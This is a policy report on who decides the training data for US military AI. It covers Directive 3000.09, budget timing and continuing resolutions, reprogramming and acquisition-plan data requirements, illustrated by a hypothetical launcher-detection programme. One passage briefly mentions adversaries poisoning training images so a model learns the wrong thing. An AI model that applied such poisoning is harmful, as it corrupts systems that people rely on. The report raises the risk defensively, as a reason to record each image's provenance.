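# How procurement, expert review and Congress shape the data behind US military AI

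## What data a military AI system needs and who decides on it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as finding a vehicle in an aerial photograph or predicting when an engine will fail. Most of it learns its task from examples. People must choose those examples, pay for them, label them with the right answers and set some aside for testing. Their decisions determine much of what the finished system can do. In the United States, officials of the Department of Defense, the companies it hires, specialists such as imagery analysts, independent testers and Congress make these decisions.

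The department's legal name remains Department of Defense, but it has had a second name since September 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order reviving the title "Department of War". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), the department may use that title in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Under the order, the older name stays controlling in statutes until the law changes. The House of Representatives voted for that change in July 2026, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* (2026), but Cole, in *Competing defense bills emerge* (2026), found no renaming provision in either chamber's December bill.

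### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

A "human in the loop" of a military AI system usually means a person who approves or can stop what the finished system does, such as an officer who looks at a target on a screen and decides whether to fire. The phrase can also mean the people who control the data used to build and test the system. This section is about control of the data.

The Department of Defense's main rule on approving a weapon's actions is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command or operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve every strike. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Outside a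 few defensive and non-lethal uses, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). The terms remain contentious, as Tan discusses in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

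Having an officer approve a system's actions cannot make up for bad data. The officer can reject a false alarm but never sees a real target that the system has missed. The 2023 directive addresses data in one clause, which calls for data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out that this language was new and connected it with the spread of deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain. The clause opens the data to inspection, but the directive does not name an official who must inspect or approve a training dataset.

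### How a classifier learns from data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, contrasts classifiers with ordinary software. To make late invoices appear in red, a programmer writes a rule about dates, and the software follows it every time. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for what a missile launcher looks like under a camouflage net, so developers give the program many pictures labeled with the correct answers, and it learns the pattern from them.

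A hypothetical programme is training a system to find mobile rocket launchers in drone and satellite images. It has 200,000 images, and 6,000 of them (3%) show a launcher. The images cover twelve operating conditions, which combine three terrains (desert, farmland and forest), two seasons (summer and winter) and two sensors (drone camera and satellite). The system also needs the 194,000 images without launchers so that it learns to tell a launcher from a fuel truck or a crane.

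Collecting images is often easier than preparing them for training. Defence research officials told GAO that the data military organisations say they have available are typically unusable for AI because they are raw and unlabelled. A label is the answer attached to an example, here "launcher" or "no launcher". In this method of training, the program gets the correct answers only from the labels. If analysts mistake 300 of the 6,000 launchers for trucks, training will make the system more likely to overlook similar launchers. One official told GAO that an adversary might also cause errors deliberately, by altering part of a training image so that the system learns the wrong thing but a person doesn't notice the change. This risk is one reason to record each image's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it afterwards. Some methods learn without labels, but department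 documents describe them as less predictable.

The developers then split the collection into training data, from which the model learns its task, and test data, which they keep out of training and use to measure how well it performs. If they hold back a fifth of the collection, they train the model on 160,000 images with 4,800 launchers and test it on 40,000 images with 1,200. They test on separate images because a large model can memorise its training images, so a high score on those may reflect only memorisation.

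The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a launcher. The training software compares the score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next score closer, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. In symbols, it looks for settings θ that make the average error (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where n is the number of training images, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's score and ℓ a penalty for the gap between score and label. Each image counts equally in that average unless the engineers decide otherwise. This is a problem when launchers are rare, because a model that always answered "no launcher" would be right on 97% of the collection without ever finding one.

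For that reason, testers measure at least the share of the 1,200 launchers that the system finds and the number of false alarms among the other 38,800 test images. If the engineers then adjust the model to do better on those images, the images have in effect become training data, and the programme needs new ones for an unbiased measurement.

Developers usually retrain a model after it has been tested and fielded, adding new images and running the process again. GAO warned that a retrained model can give different answers to inputs it has seen before. Such changes are normally the aim of retraining, but they make old test results weak evidence of how the new version will perform. For weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of changes made after the initial operational tests.

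### When the data and the battlefield differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which people use it. GAO gives the example of a model that is trained on data from vehicles in the desert and predicts repairs less accurately for vehicles elsewhere. In the launcher programme, snow, a new satellite sensor or a change in the enemy's camouflage might cause a shift.

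An average can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose the test data contain 100 launchers from each of the twelve conditions, and the system finds 95 of 100 in eleven of them but only 40 of 100 in satellite images of winter forest. Its overall rate is about 90% (1,085 of 1,200), but for a commander fighting in a winter forest with satellite images alone, it would find 40% of launchers. If nobody had collected images of that condition, the reported rate would rise to 95% (1,045 of 1,100).

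GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a good test set as large enough to give statistically relevant results and representative of the whole data set. The launcher programme's test set could meet that standard and still include no winter forest, if the whole data set has none. Somebody has to compare the data set with the places where the military expects to fight, because statistics about the images alone cannot show which places are missing.

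The Air Force has tried something close to the invented programme. In December 2020, an AI system named Artuu took over the search for enemy launchers aboard a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft during a simulated strike. According to GAO, a federal laboratory developed Artuu in 35 days, and Air Force officials thought it would need significantly more training before it could work in the real world. A system's success in conditions its builders know beforehand is weak evidence of how it will perform in others.

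### Models that arrive already trained

The government often buys access to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that a company has already trained, rather than starting with images and an untrained model as much of the above assumes. The vendor has then already chosen most of the data, for its own customers and purposes. GAO cites Stanford University researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. It also reports concern among members of Congress and others that vendors may be training models on flawed data. In some purchases, the company offered a capability before the agency had written any AI requirement, so the agency had set no terms for the data either.

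Officials keep some influence because they can pick a different vendor, adapt the model with their own examples, decide which documents or images it may consult while in use, and test it on data they choose. If the launcher programme bought a commercial image model, it could use its own 200,000 pictures to adapt and test the model, but it would have no access to the vendor's far larger collection. The programme might not know whether the vendor had trained on some of the same commercial satellite pictures. If the vendor had, the programme's test data would be less independent than they appeared.

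Recent policy has addressed a different problem with vendors, the limits they place on how the government uses their models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026 summarises the department's January 2026 AI strategy as calling for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Both measures concern use, so a vendor could drop all its restrictions and still withhold its training data.

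### Who decides, and who can refuse

The people and bodies with a say over the launcher programme's data are these:

- The programme office is the government team that manages the purchase and development of the system, and it works out what data the system needs.
- Data owners are the commands and agencies that hold existing imagery.
- Contractors collect, label and process data for payment, and build the model.
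- Subject-matter experts have operational or technical knowledge of what the data show; here they are mostly imagery analysts.
- Operational testers try the system under realistic conditions and work independently of the developer, with oversight from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title that also covers the officer's staff, issues AI policy and guidance for the whole department.
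- Congress sets defence policy in a yearly authorization act and provides the money in separate appropriations laws.

The table follows the programme's data from initial funding to retraining, and assumes the programme is well run. It includes a data sign-off, in which a named person records a decision that a dataset is fit for a stated use. This is good practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

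| Decision | Who decides | Document | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on data | Congress, at the department's request | Authorization act and appropriations law | Congress |
| Which targets and conditions the data must cover | Programme office, with future users | Acquisition plan | The official who approves the plan |
| Which existing images the programme may use | Data owners | Data-sharing agreement | Data owners |
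| What new data the contractor delivers, and what the government may do with them | Programme office and contractor | Contract | Either side, before signing |
| What counts as a launcher | Subject-matter experts | Labelling guide and label records | Experts who check the labels |
| Whether the dataset is fit for training | A named expert or official | Data sign-off | That person |
| Which images to hold back for testing | Testers | Test plan | DOT&E, for programmes it oversees |
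| Whether to field the system | The responsible acquisition official | Test report and fielding decision | That official, plus three senior officials for most autonomous weapons |
| Which new data to use in retraining | Programme office | Change record and a new sign-off | Experts and testers |

Early decisions limit later ones. Congress sets the budget, often before anyone has seen an image. If the acquisition plan then leaves out forests in winter, nobody asks data owners for those images and analysts don't label any. Testers who use only the programme's 200,000 images won't find any either, which is the main argument for letting testers collect their own data.

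A data owner who withholds imagery prevents its use, but an analyst who declines to sign off on a dataset can prevent training on it only if the programme office has agreed beforehand not to train without a signature.

The CDAO has no row in the table, although it has the broadest responsibility for AI in the department. According to GAO, the CDAO provides central guidance on responsible AI, and the military services and agencies carry it out. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department put it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In November 2024, the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) found that delays in issuing basic policy had left the CDAO's role in data and AI poorly defined and had caused confusion with the department's Chief Information Officer.

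Directive 3000.09 may not apply to the launcher programme. It exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a tool that only marks images for analysts would be exempt, including from the directive's clause on auditable data. If the department connected the same software to a weapon and used it to suggest targets for an operator to choose from, the directive would treat the combination as a semi-autonomous weapon. The data clause would then apply, but the directive still would not require review by senior officials. The department's 2020 ethical principles cover all its AI and also call for auditable data sources, but they do not specify who does the auditing or what happens to a dataset that fails.

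## Paying for data through the defence budget

The Constitution lets the Department of Defense spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Before the launcher programme can pay anyone to collect or label an image, its costs must go through a budget process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). The process starts roughly two years before the money arrives, according to *Speed, Flexibility, and Transparency*, a survey of defence budget rules (Miles and Lapadula, 2026). It goes back to a system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961.

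For fiscal 2029, which runs from 1 October 2028 to 30 September 2029, the normal steps are:

1. In the spring and summer of 2027, each military service drafts a five-year spending programme that begins with fiscal 2029. The programme office has to get its data costs into this draft.
2. In the autumn, the Secretary of Defense's staff reviews the drafts, and the White House budget office settles the totals.
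3. In early 2028, the President sends the request to Congress.
4. Over the following months, Congress writes the authorization act and the appropriations law.
5. On 1 October 2028 the fiscal year begins. If the appropriations law is in force, money starts to flow to the programme.

### Why data fit the kinds of money badly

Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, and officials call these categories "colors of money". Research, development, test and evaluation money pays for designing and testing a system, and programmes normally have two years to commit it. Procurement money pays for finished equipment, and programmes normally have three years to commit it. Operation and maintenance money pays for running forces and existing systems, and is available for one year.

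These categories suit a truck, which engineers design, a factory builds and mechanics maintain, but work on data can move back and forth between development and maintenance. When analysts first label the launcher programme's 200,000 images, they are helping to develop a system. After fielding, they may label new images to keep the system accurate as vehicles and sensors change, which looks like maintenance. If the same analysts then label images of snow so that the system can work somewhere new, that looks like development again, although their task hasn't changed.

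The department's financial rules separate operations money from research money in a way that is awkward for retraining. As Miles and Lapadula summarise them, operations money can pay for software releases that involve no significant performance improvement or extensive testing. Modernisation costs above $350,000 count as investment and need research money. Retraining usually aims to improve performance and requires new tests, so whether a relabelling job needs operations or research money could depend on its size and purpose, and the office may have budgeted for the wrong one.

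An office with one-year operations money left in September may also hurry to commit it before it expires. It could quickly buy labels for images it already has, but not images of the coming winter.

### Nineteen months for winter images

In March 2027, analysts on the launcher programme notice that an adversary has begun hiding launchers in snowy forest under a new kind of camouflage. The collection has few winter images and none of the new camouflage. Project Maven, the department's best-known effort to find objects in drone video, had a similar problem. A former official told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, that Maven's labelled data worked for deserts under clear skies but performance dropped in snow. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be...*, which CSIS published in 2023, includes the interview and warns that labelling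 is never truly finished.

By March 2027, the President would normally have already sent Congress the budget request for fiscal 2028. The first regular budget that could cover the need is the one for fiscal 2029, so the money arrives in October 2028, 19 months after the analysts noticed the problem.

That assumes Congress finishes on time. If it doesn't, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds funding near the previous year's level. A five-month resolution would delay the money until March 2029, 24 months after the need arose. The data would be delayed even longer, because the northern winter is ending in March. The table assumes collection runs from December to February and labelling takes another two months.

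| Step | Budget on time | Five-month continuing resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts recognise the need | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Money arrives | October 2028 (19 months) | March 2029 (24 months) |
| Winter collection begins | December 2028 (21 months) | December 2029 (33 months) |
| Labelled images are ready for training | May 2029 (26 months) | May 2030 (38 months) |

The five-month funding delay has delayed the data by twelve months. Until the new images are ready, the programme has to train on winter images from March 2027 or earlier. The newest of these will be more than two years old by then, or more than three with the stopgap. The average age of the whole collection may look much better, because the programme can keep adding summer images with its existing funds. It might also buy archived satellite images of past winters, but those would not show camouflage that the adversary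 adopted later.

The stopgap can block the winter images in two ways. Section 102 bars the department from using the money to start new programmes, enter multiyear contracts or raise production rates, unless the law makes an exception, according to *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the fiscal 2027 stopgap. Officials therefore can't begin winter collection if they treat it as a new project. They can begin if they treat it as part of the existing programme, but they must pay for it out of last year's amount because the extra money they requested has not arrived.

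### How often the budget is late

Most fiscal years do not follow the on-time column in the table. According to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 began under a continuing resolution or a government shutdown. The department last started a year with full appropriations in fiscal 2019.

Fiscal 2025 was the first year that the US military spent entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress wrote many exceptions into the law, so it did not simply freeze spending. The Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, received $453.8 million to match its planned schedule. An exception is easier to win for a large aircraft programme, which has a name and supporters in Congress, than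 for a dataset of winter photographs inside a research budget.

Fiscal 2026 began with a shutdown of about six weeks, followed by a stopgap and a second, brief lapse in funding. President Trump signed full-year defence appropriations on 3 February 2026, four months into the year. When the shutdown began, the department still had $382.4 billion in unexpired funds that it had not yet committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. A programme with research money left from the year before could have kept paying its labellers, but only for purposes Congress had already approved.

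Fiscal 2027 also started under a stopgap, which holds most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). On 9 December the House passed another (Scripps News, *House passes short-term government funding bill to avoid looming shutdown*, 2026). *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the bill would extend funding to 19 March 2027 and that Senate leaders were still working on a larger package that would include defence funding. If the House plan becomes law and no separate defence law follows sooner, the department will spend more than five and a half months of the year under stopgaps, slightly longer than the launcher programme did in the example.

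### Ways round the wait

The quickest way to pay for more data is to spend less on something else within the same budget line. Congress controls research money by line, and a line may cover a whole programme or several. If the launcher programme has a line of $40 million, its manager can generally move $2 million from software engineering to winter images without asking Congress, unless Congress has reserved the money for a specific purpose. A manager can just as easily take money from data when another part of the programme runs over budget.

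Moving money between budget lines is called reprogramming. For fiscal 2026, the department needed prior approval from Congress once transfers into or out of a research line passed $15 million or 20% of the line, whichever was less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanatory statement for that year's law, makes the limit cumulative, so an office can't avoid it by splitting a transfer. The limit for a $40 million line is $8 million, so a $10 million transfer to pay for the winter images would need approval.

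Miles and Lapadula cite a finding that approval takes four to six months and requires twelve signatures within the executive branch and the consent of Congress. A request that began in March 2027 might succeed between July and September, in time for the winter of 2027–28. Labelled images could then be ready in May 2028, a year earlier than through a regular budget passed on time.

Reprogramming has other limits. Every dollar has to come from another programme. Former Pentagon officials told Miles and Lapadula that appropriators, the members of Congress who write the spending laws, often cut an account the year after it gives up money. Transfers small enough to avoid prior approval can't start a new programme. Congress also caps the department's total transfers, at $6 billion for fiscal 2026. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would set the general transfer limit at $3 billion, according to a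 summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

A senior official might instead ask Congress to change the request it is already considering. Miles and Lapadula describe an informal practice called "push around", in which the Deputy Secretary and the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, work with leading appropriators to adjust amounts before the final bill. An official who tried this in March 2027 could get funding for the winter images into the fiscal 2028 law, a year earlier than by the regular route. The official would have to persuade very senior people that the images deserve their attention.

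Since fiscal 2021, a flexible funding pilot known as Budget Activity 8 has let selected software programmes pay for development, purchase and maintenance from a single appropriation. If the launcher programme were in the pilot, it would not have to decide whether relabelling was development or maintenance. It would still have to request the money on the normal schedule, and a continuing resolution would still delay an increase. Congress has declined to expand the pilot because, in its view, the department has not shown measurable benefits over ordinary funding.

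### What the AI budget figures count

The Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the fiscal 2026 category also includes autonomous systems such as drones.

The fiscal 2027 request is even harder to compare. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees drones and other uncrewed systems and received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The $225.9 million is a small fraction of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy and AI that year, so the two figures must measure different things. Breaking Defense described the $54.6 billion as research and development money, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance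 and training. The department's acting comptroller used the same $53.6 billion for a category that also included "contested logistics", meaning supply under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

Congress may never approve much of this money. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget. The department sought the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass certain spending by simple majority. It requested $350 billion for defence this way, but the budget resolutions before both chambers in summer 2026 contained $60 billion, according to CSIS.

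None of these totals shows how much is spent on data. Congress fixes research spending only down to the budget line, and a single line covers labelling along with engineers' pay, computing and tests. For operations money, it fixes only the total for each account. The books the department sends Congress to justify its request describe each programme, but some are far more detailed than others. Former Pentagon officials told Miles and Lapadula that detail makes a request easier to defend but harder to change later. For example, a manager who specifies "winter forest images" may find it harder to switch to desert ones.

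Budget totals don't show how much is spent on data, and Maven is an example. Colin Carroll, a former official who worked on the project, said in a 2022 interview quoted by CSIS that Maven received $257 million a year in research money and employed 400 people to label data. He guessed that about $100 million went to its software platform and to acquiring, curating and labelling data, but he did not separate the cost of labelling from that of the software.

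Reconciliation money can be even harder to trace. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2025 reconciliation law did not specify the type of account for some defence funds, and that no explanatory statement linked the law's provisions to budget lines.

### Whether Congress should loosen its control

The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) makes the fullest case for reform. Congress created the commission, which conducted more than 400 interviews and heard repeatedly that the budget process was too slow to respond to new threats and technology. It proposed a replacement called the Defense Resourcing System, which would change how long funds remain available, how Congress divides them into accounts and how easily officials can move them. This argument applies well to data for AI, since an adversary can repaint its launchers in a week and make existing training images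 outdated.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought more budget flexibility in a November 2025 memorandum, and the Army asked to raise the reprogramming threshold to $25 million for research and $50 million for procurement. In January 2026 appropriators rejected the Army's request and discouraged similar ones. They saw no "new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for changing thresholds or merging types of funding, and wrote that much of the time they spent on reprogramming requests went to waiting for the department to supply details. They did accept all 13 of the Army's proposals to combine budget lines.

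Congress can refuse to pay for something only if it knows what the money is for and officials then spend it on that. Appropriators complained that the department had not provided complete budget details for $23 billion of missile defence money. They also objected that it had spent nearly all of the F/A-XX fighter's fiscal 2025 funds on contract extensions of little value instead of moving to the next stage of development. Miles and Lapadula conclude that lost trust slows spending more than the rules do. Their evidence comes from interviews with former officials, former congressional staff and industry representatives. Many of these people have an interest in how the system works, but their accounts are consistent with what appropriators wrote.

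A higher threshold would not help the launcher programme much. It could save four to six months of approvals, but the programme would still take its photographs in the same winter if approval came by September. On-time appropriations, which only Congress can provide, would save the programme a year compared with a five-month stopgap.

The argument for control by budget line is also weaker for data than for ships or missiles. Congress can see how many missiles it is buying, but a research line does not show how many images a programme will label or which conditions they cover. Appropriators could ask for that information in the justification books while giving managers more freedom to move the money. But the thresholds apply to whole budget lines, so raising them for data would also loosen control over everything else those lines pay for.

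## Writing data requirements into the acquisition plan

The programme office decides which images the launcher programme gets when it writes its acquisition plan, since a budget can fund images without specifying which ones. The plan is a set of documents covering what the office will buy, how it will test the result and what rights it needs. For most military AI, the office writes these documents under a procedure called the Software Acquisition Pathway.

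The department set up the pathway in 2020, on instructions from Congress, because its older procedures suited hardware and were slow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the whole department to use it in March 2025, as Albon reported in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* (2025). *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, says programmes without a signed acquisition strategy should move to the pathway or combine it with another procedure. Programmes already delivering software can carry on, but they need a plan for moving their software work to the pathway.

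The pathway covers custom software developed for the department, so an office that only buys licences for a general-purpose model may never write the documents described here.

### Phases, documents and approvals

DoD's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) divides a programme into a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, users describe what they need and a programme manager writes strategies to meet that need. During execution, government and contractor teams build, test and release the software in successive versions.

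The decision authority, usually the head of acquisition in the military service concerned or their delegate, controls the move from planning to execution. Before execution can start, the programme needs an approved capability needs statement, user agreement, acquisition strategy, test strategy and cost estimate. The cybersecurity, intellectual property and product support strategies are usually parts of the acquisition strategy. The last column of the table lists what the launcher programme could write in each document, though the pathway's rules don't require these entries.

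| Document | Who approves or agrees it | Data it could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needs statement | The sponsor, who represents the users | The twelve operating conditions, including winter forest |
| User agreement | Sponsor and programme manager | Hours that imagery analysts will spend on labels |
| Acquisition strategy | Decision authority | Sources, quantities and delivery dates |
| Cybersecurity strategy | Decision authority | Origin of each dataset and checks for tampering |
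| Intellectual property strategy | Decision authority | Delivery of images and labels, with rights to reuse them |
| Test strategy | Decision authority, then DOT&E for programmes it oversees | Images that testers will hold back or collect |
| Product support strategy | Decision authority | Events that trigger new collection and retraining |

The intellectual property strategy is the clearest place to write in data requirements. The programme must plan, "to the maximum extent practicable", for the contractor to deliver data sets along with source code, test results and other materials the government needs to integrate, test, debug, deploy and operate the software. This list of purposes doesn't include retraining, although the strategy as a whole has to support modernisation. A contractor could argue that the finished launcher model works without its 160,000 training images, and keep them on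 that basis.

Officials also have wide freedom to shorten or merge the documents. DAU advises programmes to write documents required by regulation, rather than by law, only if they are essential. It warns that a checklist could make staff less creative about compliance, and it discourages fixed baselines for cost, schedule and performance. This is sensible advice for ordinary software, because users change their minds and programmers can change the code in a week, but a programme cannot go back and collect images it failed to take last winter.

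The pathway also gives programmes little time to prepare data. Each must show that its software works for operational use within a year of first committing money to develop it. GAO noted in 2023 that officials at two Pentagon technology offices had cautioned against rushing out a first version of AI for warfighting, because gathering data, training and testing can take longer than for ordinary software. Suppose a new programme gets its first money in March 2029, after a five-month stopgap, and commits it at once. Its first version is due by March 2030, but its first winter images won't be labelled until May. Unless the programme can find older winter images, it will have to release that version without any winter data.

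### Two invented programmes, five episodes

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway gives programme offices enough information about AI. They used about 20 policy documents, as they stood in November 2025, to work through the planning phase for two hypothetical programmes. The documents ranged from the pathway's rules to advisory guidance on AI.

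The Targeting AI programme combines camera images, radar and reports from intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where network connections are unreliable. The comparison programme is a flight planner that uses fixed rules, with no learning from examples, to compute fuel-efficient routes from aircraft performance figures, airspace restrictions and weather. Both programmes use the same pathway, so a weakness that hurts only the targeting programme probably comes from how the pathway's rules handle AI rather than from their general looseness.

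The planning work falls into five episodes:

1. obtaining and labelling data and negotiating rights to them
2. designing the tests
3. securing each release and recording what went into it
4. monitoring and updating the system after fielding
5. setting limits on its use and arranging human supervision.

For each episode, Lugo and Davis identified the documents that the office would have to write and looked up the policy guidance on what to put in them. They coded the guidance as explicit if it contained a direct mandate, assigned a role, set a trigger for a decision or required specific content. They coded it as partial if it offered a relevant document or general advice but lacked the detail, standards or triggers that offices would need to manage the risk consistently. The third code, absent, meant there was no meaningful guidance at that point, and none of the five concerns received it.

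| Concern | Code | What the guidance supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Protection of sensitive data, early planning for rights | Provenance, label quality, dataset versions, data for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, plus CDAO guidance on measuring AI performance | The AI guidance is separate from the core pathway rules |
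| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security checks throughout development, including on suppliers | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Monitoring and control of updates | Thresholds for falling performance, triggers for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability, limits on use and human override | A required document or review that applies them |

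For the flight planner, Lugo and Davis judged the same guidance generally sufficient in all five episodes.

### Why data governance was only partial

The targeting programme has to address data in three documents: a program protection plan, an intellectual property strategy and a data strategy. Policy on the protection plan explicitly covers guarding sensitive information, which could include training images, against theft and compromise. An office could follow that policy fully and still have badly labelled images. Policy on intellectual property explicitly requires programmes to plan early for the data rights they will need.

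Policy on the data strategy is much vaguer. The department's goals are for all its data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure, and it assigns officials to look after broad areas of data. But no rule defines "trustworthy" as a maximum share of wrong labels in one programme's dataset. The policies also don't clearly require the plan to define how the programme will record a dataset's provenance or number its versions, or what data the programme must receive for retraining.

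Lugo and Davis expect the harm to show up late. A programme could secure enough protection and rights to field its first version, then find that nobody had kept the labels and documentation it needed for the next one. The flight planner avoids this because weather and airspace data already have owners who keep them up to date, whereas the labels on launcher images have no owner until the programme assigns one.

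Only one of the two authors had worked in defence acquisition, and that author assigned all of these codes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. The rating for testing looks the most open to dispute. It depends on CDAO guidance outside the core pathway rules, which Lugo and Davis concede an office could miss. Human oversight also has extensive guidance outside the pathway, but the author coded it as partial because no pathway document or review applies that guidance. A stricter reader might have coded testing as partial as well.

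The finding on data is more reliable, since anyone can search the texts for a minimum standard on labels. It still covers only policy documents, not real programmes, and an office with a good data engineer may write excellent requirements without being told to. But as Lugo and Davis point out, this requires the government to know already what to ask for, and an office that doesn't is likely to accept whatever approach the contractor proposes.

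They propose a new branch of the pathway for AI, in addition to those for applications and for software embedded in weapons and other military hardware. Programmes on this branch would attach an "AI Data Annex" to their data strategy, setting requirements for training and evaluation data. Programmes would also have to define what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version or a fresh authorisation, and keep a record linking each model to the data behind it.

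Even an annex required only by regulation would be an improvement. At present an office can leave label quality out of its plan without anyone making a decision about it. If the annex were required, a named official would have to agree to go without it, because the decision authority must approve any tailoring as part of the acquisition strategy. However, the annex would add paperwork to a pathway that Congress and the department created to get rid of paperwork. It would also be easy to drop, because decision authorities can tailor documents required only by regulation and the January 2026 AI strategy set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law.

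### The missing department-wide guidance

In June 2023, GAO reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and that none of the military services had their own. Officials had been working on an AI version of the pathway guidance but had not issued it by December 2022. One official said work on department-wide guidance had paused while the new CDAO set its priorities. An Army official told GAO that, without guidance, commands could approach procurement as they saw fit.

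GAO recommended that the department issue guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each write their own. The department agreed with all four recommendations, but GAO's status report, whose latest entry is from May 2025, lists them all as open. GAO rates the department-wide recommendation "partially addressed", citing a 2023 strategy, a 2024 implementation plan and a draft decision aid then under internal review. The department had also promised information on access to AI training data. The services were waiting for the CDAO. In October 2026, GAO recommended that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

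Newer rules fill part of the gap. DoW's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September, too late for Lugo and Davis to consider. Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that it requires software teams to record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". That wording suits teams that use an AI assistant to write code more than teams that train image classifiers, though officials could apply it to both. Even if they did, the launcher programme would have to list its datasets but not show that the labels were right.

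The department does produce standard contract language when it has a political order to carry out. In October 2026 it issued templates for buying large language models, including wording that specifies what documentation vendors must submit. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the templates implement President Trump's July 2025 order on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" in AI, and that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. The templates address how language models answer questions, not the quality of military training data. The department issued them 15 months after the order, but it was still reviewing a draft decision aid 23 months after GAO's recommendation.

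### Practice in the services

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes how the services have acquired AI so far. The Air Force has the most structured method, a guidebook developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that guides managers from defining the problem to specifying what the contractor must deliver. The guidebook is informal, and programme offices use it inconsistently. The Army tends to buy AI as a component of an existing vehicle or aircraft programme, so that programme's needs shape the acquisition strategy and the test plan. The Navy has a shared software factory and has run a prize competition that gave entrants access to government datasets, but it built its systems around maritime warfare.

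As a result, one service may be unable to use another's data. If the Army wants to retrain a Navy model, it needs examples from its own operations. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, warns that the work will stall if the two services label or store their data differently. In the launcher programme, one service's analysts might label a launcher under a tarpaulin "launcher" while another's label it "unidentified vehicle". If engineers merged the two collections without noticing, the model would learn from contradictory labels. Courtney describes this as a structural risk and doesn't document a case in which it made a programme fail.

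The department's 2024 manual on testing AI includes a Data Card, a form that describes a dataset. According to Courtney, no binding standard governs how offices structure the cards or which labelling conventions the data must follow, so two services can each complete a card and still have incompatible data. Courtney proposes common standards and a binding instruction requiring every contractor to deliver the cards. Each model transferred between services would also come with an "AI bill of materials" that includes the card and records the model's training history, any pre-trained components and the government's rights to each part.

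### A data requirement for the launcher programme

The launcher programme's office could write its requirement in one sentence: "The contractor shall deliver a high-quality, representative dataset of at least 200,000 labelled images suitable for training an AI model."

A drone camera recording 30 frames a second takes 200,000 pictures in less than two hours. The contractor could film one launcher and a few trucks in the desert on a summer afternoon, label every frame and deliver the required number of images. The office could object that the images were not "representative", but it would be arguing about what the word meant after the contractor had done the work.

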